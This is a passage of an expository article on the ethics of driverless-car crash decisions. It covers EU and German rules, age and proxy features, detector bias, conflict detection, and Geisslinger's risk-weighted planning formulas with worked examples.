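The binding rules therefore leave a designer a lot of freedom. The number of people at risk is not a personal characteristic, and crossing against a red light is a behaviour rather than a trait like those on the German list. A planner that minimises the number of injuries and one that gives less weight to harming careless pedestrians could probably both comply, even though they would sometimes hit different people.

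*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU rules in March 2026 without changing Annex II. Manufacturers may still register only 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year under the EU scheme, except for cars that drive themselves only to park. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h while parking themselves and must avoid colliding with anyone who crosses or cuts into their path. For these cars, regulators have tried to prevent the dilemma by limiting speed instead of deciding how the car should resolve it.

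### Recommendations and United Nations rules

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission published twenty non-binding recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. As Geisslinger and colleagues note, the group regards dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. A car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash should follow from how it distributes risk all the time, which should correct for the greater vulnerability of people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The recommendations do not specify how to weigh one large risk against several small ones, or how to rank passengers. Geisslinger and colleagues also cite the group's call for a "culture of responsibility" to support their discount for fault. That recommendation mainly concerns the obligations of people who develop, deploy and use the vehicles, so it is weak support for giving less protection to a pedestrian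 at fault.

United Nations vehicle regulations apply in the countries that adopt them. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, but it does not rank potential victims by number, age or fault. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN's vehicle forum adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving, No. 185, in late June 2026. A new UN regulation takes at least six months to enter into force, so No. 185 was not yet binding in early December.

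According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, a "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe), and monitoring once the vehicle is on the road. An authority could use a safety case to question a manufacturer's crash policy, but evidence that a car rarely crashes does not establish how it should choose between a pedestrian and two cyclists.

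### When the public disagrees with the rules

Like these rules, Moral Machine users put people before animals. They disagreed with the rules most clearly about age. Awad and colleagues warned in 2018 that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why and face a strong backlash the first time a driverless car sacrifices children.

One reason to follow public opinion is that an unpopular crash rule could slow the adoption of safer cars, as Bonnefon and colleagues worry. Another is democratic, since everyone who uses the roads bears the risk and fourteen appointed experts have no obvious authority to overrule them.

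The main opposing argument is that a majority cannot vote away people's equal standing. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, notes that German law regards all human lives as equally valuable, and that permitting algorithms to decide over life and death could be understood as approving of unequal worth. The concern is stronger for software than for a driver's panicked swerve, because a manufacturer would write the preference down, have it approved and apply it in every car.

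The conflict between the public and the law over gender, fitness and social status largely disappears when researchers let people ask for equal treatment, as Bigman and Gray did. Age is harder, because the same surveys and the Moral Machine's sliders give conflicting results. Age also differs from gender in a morally important way, because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A policy of sparing the young could therefore benefit each person over a whole life, and a newborn would gain expected years from it. This reasoning resembles the Commission's argument about vaccination, and a defender of age weights could use it against the Commission's own ban.

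The argument does not work for people who are already old when the policy begins. A 75-year-old would bear the extra risk without having had the extra protection. If the reason for sparing the young is that they have more years left, the same reason would favour healthy people over those whose illness or disability shortens their life expectancy, which few supporters of sparing children would accept. Together with the conflicting survey evidence, these two problems make a fairly good case for the legal ban, at least until somebody can justify an age weight that avoids them.

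### Deleting a feature does not delete its influence

A designer can formally comply with a ban on using age by removing it from the inputs. But a learning algorithm can still recover much of its effect from proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about the forbidden one. Height, body mass, walking speed and being near a school are all proxies for age.

Suppose people's choices depend on whether someone is a child, with a weight of 2, and do not depend on height. The designer removes the forbidden feature "child" but keeps "shorter than 1.4 m". If 90% of people below that height are children and 2% of taller people are, the average utility of sparing someone is 2 × 0.90 = 1.80 for short people and 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 for tall ones. A model fitted to these averages gives shortness a weight of 1.76, which is 88% of the weight people gave to "child". It also gives short adults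 most of a child's priority, which neither the designer nor the people making the choices wanted.

A neural network that works from camera images doesn't need such a list, because a child's size, proportions and gait are visible in the images. Removing the label "child" from its training data would not remove that information.

Proxies can also enter through the harm estimate, even without human labels. Geisslinger and colleagues' injury formula leaves out age but includes body mass. With the coefficients used earlier, a 30 kg child hit at 10 m/s has a severity of 0.42, against 0.40 for a 75 kg adult. All else being equal, the planner would steer towards the adult. This proxy is easy to remove, because giving every pedestrian the same mass hardly changes the estimates.

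### Protection or discrimination?

A more accurate injury model would distinguish more sharply between pedestrians of different ages. Brian Tefft's study of US crashes, *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), estimated that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. An engineer who wants good harm estimates therefore has a reason to include frailty.

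In a hypothetical case, a car must steer towards one of two pedestrians, aged 30 and 75. Either way, it has a 0.3 chance of hitting that person, at the same speed. The model's inputs include walking speed but not age. It has learned that slow walkers suffer worse injuries, so it assigns a severity of 0.4 to the younger person and 0.6 to the older one.

| What the planner minimises | Cost of steering towards the younger person | Cost of steering towards the older person | Choice |
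|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.30 | 0.30 | Tie |
| Serious injuries | 0.12 | 0.18 | Towards the younger person |
| Lost years of healthy life | 4.8 | 1.8 | Towards the older person |

In the last row, the younger person is assumed to lose 40 healthy years to a serious injury and the older person 10. The same information about frailty can thus count for or against an older person, depending on what the planner minimises.

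The second row can be defended as protection. Every serious injury counts the same, whoever suffers it, and the planner only predicts which side is more likely to suffer one. But the younger person could object that the car hit them because their body is sturdier. The philosopher Patrick Lin has raised a similar problem with two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that minimises injuries would hit the careful rider, who is more likely to survive.

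No planner can give the two pedestrians both the same chance of being hit and the same risk of serious injury. If each has a 0.3 chance of being hit, the older person has the higher risk of serious injury. To give both the same injury risk of 0.12, the planner would have to limit the older person's chance of being hit to 0.2. Whether the second row complies with German law depends on what counts as a weighting. The ban probably covers this use of frailty, because "physical constitution" is on the official list of examples and is the only thing that decides between the pedestrians here, though one could argue that a forecast isn't a weighting. The EU's instruction to consider vulnerability fits more easily with protecting people who have no car body around them.

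In ordinary driving, German traffic rules require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help. A driverless car must obey them too, so it needs to recognise these groups. Slowing down for a frail pedestrian usually delays other people only a little. The software may therefore have to use apparent age when setting its speed but ignore it when choosing between two victims. Some cases fall between these two, such as giving an older pedestrian more room by passing closer to a young cyclist.

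A regulator could look for proxies by replacing a simulated pedestrian with one of a different age, with a realistic build and walking speed for that age, and comparing how often the car steers towards each group. If the rates differ, someone still has to judge whether the reason is acceptable. Changing only the pedestrian's recorded age would not be enough. In the example with the two pedestrians, the planner never receives an age, so its choice would stay the same.

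### People whom the car detects less reliably

Giving everyone equal weight does not help a person whom the car has failed to detect. In studies of camera-based pedestrian detectors, the clearest gap is between children and adults. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), Martim Brandao tested 24 leading detectors of the time, and all of them missed children more often than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 street images. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. At night, they also missed women more often than men.

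The evidence on skin colour is less consistent. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that detectors performed about five percentage points worse on average for people with darker skin, and that neither time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians explained the gap. The first version of Xinyue Li and colleagues' study reported a 7.5-point gap in 2023, but the revised version's summary emphasises age instead.

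If a car detects one group of people less reliably than another, it in effect gives that group less weight. Suppose a car misses 20% of adults and 40% of children in some situation, and assigns an expected harm of 0.12 to each person it detects. Its average estimate over many encounters is 0.096 for an adult and 0.072 for a child. Although the planner gives both a weight of 1, the car behaves as though a child counted for a quarter less than an adult.

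These figures come from single images, while a moving car takes many each second. If misses were independent, a detector with these rates would miss a child in five consecutive images about 1% of the time and an adult about 0.03% of the time. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 1, but the detector would be about thirty times as likely to miss the child as the adult. But consecutive images are similar, so misses tend to repeat. Many driverless cars also use lidar and radar, which should make skin colour matter much less. Those sensors help less with size, because a small body also reflects fewer laser pulses.

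Even a short delay in detecting a pedestrian can cause a collision. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 6.25 m, ignoring its reaction time. It stops in time if it detects an adult 10 m ahead, but if it detects a child half a second later, at 5 m, it hits the child at about 4.5 m/s.

Detecting an object may not be enough either. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the official findings on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software detected her about six seconds before the crash, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never produced a reasonable plan to avoid her.

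A ban on weighting people by age does not cover a detector that misses more children, because the detector applies no weight to anyone. Test requirements can address the problem more directly. The EU's 2026 rules for self-parking cars require tests with the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The tests place this object behind curves, on ramps and in parking spaces. But the European Commission lets the manufacturer specify the object's size, so the protection of a crawling toddler may depend on the manufacturer's choice.

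## Recognising a moral conflict

Most driving decisions, such as choosing the smoother of two safe trajectories or waiting for a gap in traffic, raise no moral question. To treat moral conflicts differently, the software must first distinguish them from these decisions. It cannot do so by minimising a weighted sum of considerations, because some trajectory always has the lowest total, and that total does not show whether the considerations all favoured the same trajectory.

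### Scoring each consideration separately

A more useful test keeps the considerations apart. The software gives each option a cost on every consideration, such as total expected harm, where lower is better. Writing *c*ₖ(*a*) for the cost of option *a* on consideration *k*, option *a* is best on everything if

*c*ₖ(*a*) ≤ *c*ₖ(*b*) for every consideration *k* and every other option *b*

If no option meets this condition, the software reports a conflict.

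In the running example, total expected harm is 0.20 for staying in lane and 0.16 for swerving, which favours swerving. Fault favours staying, because the pedestrian crossed unlawfully and the two cyclists did nothing wrong. Neither option is best on both, so there is a conflict.

Whether the test finds a conflict depends on which considerations it includes. If total harm is the only one, the test can never find a conflict, because some option always has the lowest total. Adding a consideration can create a conflict but cannot remove one. A car that ignored fault would therefore swerve in the example without detecting a conflict.

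A moral conflict can be easy to resolve. If a car can avoid a child only by scraping a parked van, the test reports a conflict between life and property, though hardly anyone would hesitate. The test can also miss a hard choice. If each of two courses would kill one blameless adult, the options are equal on everything the test compares, and the software reports no conflict. An interview published by Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, defines a dilemma more broadly, as any case where a car cannot fulfil its obligations to all road users and its passengers at once. This definition covers the tie, but applying it requires someone to list the obligations.

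Applied strictly, the test would also report a conflict almost always, because a planner compares hundreds of trajectories and the safest is rarely also the quickest and smoothest. Designers can reduce these reports by having the software ignore small differences. But if it ignored differences in expected harm of up to 0.05, it would miss the conflict in the running example, because staying in lane would count as good enough on harm and best on fault. It would also miss the conflict if it overestimated the chance of hitting each cyclist by just over five percentage points, because staying in lane would then look best on both harm and fault.

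### Indirect signs of a conflict

A simpler signal is that no collision-free trajectory remains. Noothigattu et al. and Mbrice et al. both reserve their systems for roughly this situation. But an unavoidable collision doesn't always involve a moral conflict. If a child runs out and nobody else is nearby, braking hard is best on every consideration, even if the car still hits the child. "Collision-free" also needs a probability threshold. In the running example, swerving has a 64% chance of hitting nobody if the risks to the two cyclists are independent.

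A choice model's prediction close to 50% may also signal a moral conflict. Kim and colleagues checked whether such predictions correspond to dilemmas that people find hard. They used their hierarchical model to estimate each user's weights from 22,451 judgements by 1,727 US users of the Moral Machine, or 13 each. They then used the weights to calculate the probability *p* that the user would choose to swerve, and defined certainty as |*p* − 0.5|. They left out answers that took more than 120 seconds, since users could leave and come back. Users tended to answer more slowly when the model's certainty was low.

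This is reasonable evidence that the model captures something about difficulty, but its strength is hard to judge because Kim and colleagues plot the relationship without reporting a correlation coefficient. People also take longer to read crowded pictures, whatever the moral question, and the analysis does not separate this effect from moral difficulty. A car cannot wait for human answers, but researchers could use slow answers to mark hard cases in training data. Kim and colleagues also suggest learning from response times directly, since a quick answer may mean the person sees a large difference between the options.

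Even a reliable measure of difficulty could miss a moral conflict. In the earlier example with three voters, the model gave Anna a 54% chance of choosing to stay in lane and Carla a 16% chance. Anna's certainty is 0.04 and Carla's is 0.34, so the signal would appear for Anna but not for Carla, although both face the same conflict between harm and fault.

The software could also look for disagreement among the people who labelled similar cases or among several models. For example, it could run three models of fault and flag cases where their verdicts differ.

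| Signal | Example of a false alarm | Example of a missed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No collision-free trajectory | Only one person is at risk, and braking is best for them | Crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room |
| Prediction close to 50% | The two options are identical | Nearly everyone resolves the conflict the same way |
| People or models disagree | Some people answered carelessly | Every model lacks the same feature |

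### Divided opinion or too little data

A prediction of 50% can mean that people are evenly divided, or that the model has too little data for a reliable estimate. Researchers estimating the share of people who would stay in lane might begin by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

| Answers so far | Best estimate | Range with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
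| 2 stay, 2 swerve | 50% | 15% to 85% |
| 500 stay, 500 swerve | 50% | 47% to 53% |

Only the last row is good evidence of an even division. Kim and colleagues' model behaves similarly. It starts from the assumption that the group's average weights are zero, so it predicts 50% for every dilemma before it receives any answers.

A neural network usually outputs a single probability without a range. Engineers can train several copies on different random samples of the data and compare their predictions. If all the copies predict about 50%, people are probably divided. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the predictions are largely guesswork.

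The distinction matters because collecting more answers can fix a lack of data but cannot resolve a real disagreement among respondents. Even when every copy predicts 50%, respondents may seem divided because of a missing feature. For example, half of them may imagine that the pedestrian is fleeing an attacker.

### Rare conflicts and scarce examples

Serious conflicts are rare, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of serious conflicts and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary situations. If one situation in 100,000 is a serious conflict, 10 million situations contain 100 conflicts. The detector finds 99 of these and also flags about 10,000 ordinary situations, so only about 1% of its alarms are genuine. If the car brakes hard at every alarm, the detector may cause more crashes than it helps with. With a stricter threshold, it would raise fewer false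 alarms but miss more conflicts.

Some conflicts go unnoticed because an earlier part of the software fails. LaCroix points out that the software in the Uber test car in the Tempe crash made no allowance for jaywalkers. A test for conflicts cannot count harm to someone in the road if the software makes no allowance for people being there.

Training a detector on examples is difficult for the same reason. LaCroix notes that, besides the lack of agreed right answers, crashes are rare in driving data. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows how scarce even loosely relevant pictures are. To assemble test images for ethical dilemmas, its researchers ran a pedestrian detector over their leftover images, then hand-picked 50 that clearly showed pedestrians in the car's path. Of the 824 images in the finished test, 99 were for ethical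 dilemmas. Even a picture of a pedestrian ahead is not a record of a moral conflict. Engineers can simulate any number of conflicts, but a detector trained on them learns its designers' idea of what a conflict is.

Testing is somewhat easier than training because a test doesn't need an agreed right answer. In *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turn widely accepted moral principles into rules about how a system's behaviour should change when the scenario changes. For instance, if a car steers away from three people and towards one, adding a fourth person to the larger group should not make it steer towards that group. Engineers could check a conflict detector in the same way by swapping left and right in a scenario, which should not change its output. Such tests reveal inconsistency, but a detector that passes them all can still miss a relevant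 consideration.

### Do such dilemmas happen?

Many people in the field think this effort is misplaced because cars will hardly ever have to choose between victims. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car could be in such a dilemma and still have enough control to decide anything. A car travelling slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the dilemma, while one travelling too fast to avoid it probably cannot choose whom to hit.

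Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from vehicle dynamics and the limits on what a car can know. Davnall argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because tyres have limited grip and steering leaves less of it for braking. A rough calculation supports this at low speeds but not at high ones. It assumes that the tyres can accelerate the car at 8 m/s² in any direction, and ignores the time needed to turn the wheels and straighten up again. At 10 m/s, the car stops in 6.25 m but needs 7.1 m to move 2 m sideways. At 20 m/s, it needs 25 m to stop but only 14 m to move sideways. A braking car would then hit a pedestrian 18 m ahead at about 10.6 m/s, while a swerving car could miss them. Davnall's argument is therefore strongest when the car is slow or cannot tell what is beside it.

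Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids make a different objection, which would hold even if dilemmas were common. Trolley cases leave out who was responsible for the danger and assume that the outcomes are known. Real crashes involve risk, and Nyholm and Smids consider reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies to both objections. Some dilemmas seem plausible. For example, a bus might swerve into the car's lane on a narrow bridge, so that the car can hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. But Keeling mainly argues that trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened. No gas fits the ideal gas law exactly, yet the law helps to explain how real gases behave. Similarly, an invented case can show which properties of an action matter. Suppose a motorcyclist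 is skidding towards a crowd, and a car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who would die. Keeling thinks the car is morally permitted to brake instead. If so, minimising harm cannot be all that matters.

On risk, Keeling uses the standard formula for expected utility, in which the best action is the one that maximises

Σ *cr*(*ω*ᵢ) × *u*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *cr*(*ω*ᵢ) is the car's degree of belief that the world is in state *i*, for example that the pedestrian will step out, and *u*(*x*ᵢ) is the moral value of the outcome in that state. Keeling argues that trolley cases help determine *u*, which is needed whether or not the outcome is certain.

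This is a good answer to the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant, but it does not show that they are sufficient. The formula values each outcome separately and then averages those values. Someone who objects to exposing one person to a very high risk cares about how the risk is distributed. Trolley cases such as the Moral Machine's cannot test that concern because the deaths in them are certain.

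Keeling's reply also leaves open how often dilemmas occur. In August 2026 David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, called the trolley problem a myth, arguing that a driverless car should in theory never reach a point where it cannot prevent an accident (Caradisiac, *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*). That is hard to reconcile with the Santa Monica crash seven months earlier, although that crash involved no known choice between victims. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) had already concluded that automated cars would sometimes crash even if every sensor and algorithm worked perfectly, and noted that a car, unlike a train, can steer and so may have some choice about where it crashes.

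Even rare moral dilemmas add up over enough driving. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an argument by Samuel Schwartz that people drive about 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so one dilemma per 12 billion miles would still mean about 1,000 a year. The dilemma rate is only an illustration. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives a US death rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, about 143 people would die on the road in the 12 billion miles driven for each dilemma.

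### What Waymo's crash record can show

Waymo reports that over about 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries (*Waymo déclare que ses véhicules autonomes étaient impliqués dans des accidents*). An insurers' institute found 68% fewer crashes per mile in a smaller sample from 2021 to 2024 (*Les voitures autonomes Waymo ont été impliquées dans 68% d'accidents en moins*). This is good evidence that the cars crash less often. Fewer crashes probably also mean fewer dilemmas, which partly supports Twohig.

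But Waymo's record is far too short to show that dilemmas do not occur. If they arise once per 12 billion miles, Waymo should expect about 0.02 of them in 270 million miles. Even if the company had checked every mile and found none, it could rule out only rates above about one per 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. At that rate, about 133,000 dilemmas would occur worldwide each year.

The published figures also count only crashes, so they do not show which alternatives the planner rejected. Outside researchers mostly rely on crash reports, such as those *AVOID* (Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023) collected from California's motor vehicle department and the federal regulator. These reports leave out any conflict that ended without a collision.

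*Waymo invente un “conducteur humain virtuel” pour tester ses voitures autonomes* (Servan, 2026) describes ReD, a simulated careful human driver with which Waymo compares its cars. ReD could help identify moral conflicts, because replaying a crash with it might show whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash. To find dilemmas, Waymo would also have to check whether each way of sparing one person endangered another. Its planning logs could show this if the company published the results.

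### Conflicts in everyday driving

Conflicts with lower stakes are much more common. In an article republished by *Smithsonian* magazine, Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction" and argues that ordinary ones, such as approaching a crosswalk, raise harder questions because a whole society has to agree on the answers. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that cars distribute risk between road users throughout normal driving, and that a simple rule such as "hit the brakes" does not avoid the question of how to distribute it.

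Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about one such situation. A car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is currently empty. The interview materials present three basic options:

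| Option | Passenger arrives on time | Cyclist has enough room | Car obeys the lane rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pass within the lane | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pass using the opposite lane | Yes | Yes | No |

No option is best in every column, so this is a conflict under the formal test. A test for unavoidable collisions would not detect it, because the car can avoid a collision by staying behind the cyclist.

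The experts' answers to more general questions yielded 13 categories of reasons, including safety, legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness. When they predicted that the car would follow the cyclist, they mostly cited the law and safety, but at least six thought it should overtake despite the lines. Only one, the sole legal specialist, explicitly said it should stay behind. Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines: always put safety first; obey the law by default; and allow limited departures from the law when obeying it would defeat more important values and safety is fully maintained.

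Experts on both sides cited safety. Some wanted to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while others thought that a car crawling behind a cyclist would disrupt traffic and create danger. Safety therefore has to be defined before a designer can enter it in the formal test as a single consideration. The guidelines don't define it either. In the scenario, no safe passing zone is visible, so the experts were partly disagreeing about whether overtaking fully maintains safety. The interviewers mainly asked what the car would do, so not all the experts said what it should do.

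### A supervisor that calls for a new plan

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, built software that monitors this kind of conflict. It scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 on behalf of the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker who made the lane rule. Each score stays at 1 until the car exceeds a limit, and then falls exponentially:

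score = exp(−0.2 × excess)

For the policymaker, the excess is how far the car has crossed the centre line, in metres. For the driver, it is the time beyond 10 seconds that the car has spent within 12 m of the cyclist. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes closer than 8 m, and falls further if the car stays that close for more than 5 seconds. If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor requests a new trajectory from the planner. For the policymaker and the driver, this happens at an excess of about 1.8, which is 1.8 m over the line or 1.8 seconds over the 10-second limit.

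The researchers simulated one overtaking scene with and without the supervisor. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed into the opposite lane, passed the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores fell during the manoeuvre and then returned to 1.

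Overtaking saved 17 seconds, but that is little evidence of whether it was right. The supervisor only triggered replanning. The car overtook because the planner could lower the penalty for entering a forbidden area when it replanned, so the researchers had decided in advance that the car could break the lane rule. They acknowledge that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values and cannot determine whether passing is safe with oncoming traffic or poor visibility.

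The threshold also affects when the car reacts. With a threshold of 0.9, the driver's score would trigger a new plan after about 10.5 seconds of close following, and with 0.5, after about 13.5 seconds. A high threshold makes the car replan too often, while a low one leaves it following a poor plan for longer.

A low score may only mean that the current trajectory is a bad one, so to establish that there is a conflict, the planner would have to look for a trajectory that keeps all three scores above 0.7. If it finds one, the car can take it without anyone having to give up much. If it finds none, the car faces a conflict that none of the trajectories considered can resolve.

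### After the software detects a conflict

The most useful response is often to slow down early. If the software predicts a conflict two seconds ahead, braking now may prevent it. In the earlier example of a pedestrian walking towards a crossing against a red light, a slightly slower car could brake in time instead of having to swerve. The planner can also search for options it had excluded, such as stopping on an empty verge.

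If there is time, the car can leave the decision to a person. Five of the experts expected the human driver to take over and pass the cyclist. A robotaxi has no driver, but it could wait behind the cyclist while a remote operator looked at the scene. Neither is possible in the last second before a crash, so the planner has to weigh the considerations by a method its designers chose beforehand.

In either case, the car can store the separate scores for each option and record which option it chose. Investigators could then see which consideration the car overrode, and researchers could show people the scene and collect their judgements about a conflict that really happened.

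## Weighing conflicting principles when planning a path

A planner usually weighs conflicting considerations with a cost function, which adds up everything undesirable about a trajectory, and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. Geisslinger and colleagues design their planner around five ethical principles: keep total risk low, spread risk evenly, avoid the worst injuries, discount risks that people are responsible for, and stay below a maximum acceptable risk. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) later changed one of the formulas and surveyed the public about the weights.

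### Sorting the trajectories

The planner starts from a route along the lanes and varies how far to the left or right of it the car should be in two seconds and how fast it should be going by then. Five sideways positions and six speeds, for example, give 30 candidate trajectories, each a smooth curve from the car's current position. Geisslinger also tried planning further ahead, but this took more computing time and brought no significant improvement. The planner then estimates the risk to every road user under every trajectory.

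Next, it sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. The lowest level contains trajectories that the car could not physically drive. Above it are those that run into something, then those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, *R*max, and finally the valid ones. The planner considers only the highest level that has any trajectories in it, and the cost function depends on whether that level is the valid one:

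J_total = J_risk + J_mobility + J_comfort, if a valid trajectory exists

J_total = J_risk, if none exists

In ordinary driving, the planner therefore trades risk against time and comfort, but only among trajectories below the limit. In an emergency, it ignores time and comfort. The car follows the best-scoring trajectory for one time step, and then the planner plans again.

Several road users may endanger the car's occupants at once, so the planner combines those risks before comparing the result with the limit, *R*max. The formula is 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…, so two risks of 0.1 combine to 0.19. Geisslinger and colleagues (2022) do not give a value for *R*max. They think it should come from a public debate about how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

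### Four principles in one formula

The risk cost combines the other four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Write Rᵢ for the expected harm to road user *i*, Hᵢ for the severity of a collision for that person, rᵢ for the fault discount and *n* for the number of road users. Then

J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n

J_E = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ

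J_R = (r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ) / n

J_B is the average risk, so minimising it minimises total risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle. J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users. J_M depends only on the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Because J_M contains no small probabilities, it would be much larger than the other terms, so the exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks it. J_R reduces how much the risk to someone responsible for the danger counts in J_B, but does not affect J_E or J_M. It also slightly discounts the risk to motor vehicles whose drivers obey every rule, because the vehicles' mass and speed create most of the danger in traffic.

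Geisslinger uses three invented choices between two people to argue that no principle should decide alone.

| Only principle | Option it selects | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0; the other is safe | Each has a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equal risk | Both certainly suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1; the other is safe |
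| Least severe worst harm | Both certainly suffer harm, 0.6 and 0.5 | Each has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

The equality case is the most convincing, since nobody would choose to injure two people as badly as possible just to treat them alike. The other two cases are less clear-cut. In the last row, total expected harm is 1.1 for the selected option and 1.0 for the rejected one, and a reasonable person might accept two certain moderate injuries to avoid an even chance of the greatest possible harm.

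If the fault discount is too large, the planner can favour trajectories that endanger the person responsible. This could happen with the formula for J_R printed in the 2022 preprint, which does not divide by the number of road users. With three road users, any discount above one third would make harm to the responsible person count as a benefit. Geisslinger warns of this danger in his dissertation and divides by *n*, as in the formulas above, so that a responsible person's risk always adds to the total.

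Dividing by *n* does not fully remove the danger, because raising the safest person's risk still reduces inequality. If two trajectories differ only in that one exposes the safest person to slightly more risk, the formula ranks the riskier one higher when w_E is more than (1 − r)/2 times w_B. For a person with no discount, that threshold is half of w_B, so equal weights exceed it. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, because an outcome can be more equal even though it is worse for somebody and better for nobody. Few real trajectories change only one person's risk, but a designer can rule the problem out for law-abiding people, who have no discount, by keeping w_E below half of w_B.

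### The pedestrian and the cyclists again

In the running example, staying in lane has an expected harm of 0.20 for a pedestrian who crossed unlawfully, and swerving has an expected harm of 0.08 for each of two cyclists. The terms below use three road users and r = 0.5 for the pedestrian.

| Term | Stay in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk (J_B) | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Fault discount (J_R) | 0.033 | 0 |
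| Total risk less discount | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| Inequality (J_E) | 0.133 | 0.053 |
| Worst harm, before the exponent | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the car stays, the pedestrian's risk differs from each cyclist's by 0.20 and the cyclists' risks are equal, so the average difference across the three pairs is 0.40/3, or about 0.13. If it swerves, the two nonzero differences are 0.08 each.

Worst harm is the same for both courses, so it doesn't affect the choice. Total risk minus the discount is 0.02 lower for staying, while inequality is 0.08 lower for swerving. The car therefore stays if w_E is less than a quarter of w_B and swerves if it is more, as it is when the two weights are equal.

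The weights also determine whether fault can matter. In this example, the car stays in its lane only if

r > 0.2 + 1.2 × (w_E / w_B)

With no weight on equality, the break-even discount is 0.2, as before. If w_E is two thirds of w_B, the break-even discount reaches 1, a value the planner does not allow. With equal weights, the car would therefore swerve towards the cyclists however recklessly the pedestrian had behaved, and the choice of r would make no difference.

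Even someone who is in no danger can change the result. Suppose a fourth person is standing well back from the kerb, safe whichever course the car takes. There are now four people and six pairs to average over, and the break-even point for w_E rises from 0.25 to about 0.32 times w_B. If w_E is 0.3 times w_B, adding this bystander makes the car stay in its lane instead of swerving. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of people and pairs to keep each term on the same scale in every scene, but the balance between the terms still varies.

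The moral decision is how much weight to give each principle. Two engineers could agree on every probability, every injury and the pedestrian's share of the blame, but choose different weights and build cars that endanger different people. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports the related criticism that ethical planners do not make clear how designers select the principles or how the software resolves conflicts between them. Publishing the formula answers only part of this criticism, because readers still need a reason for the weights.

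### Asking people for the weights

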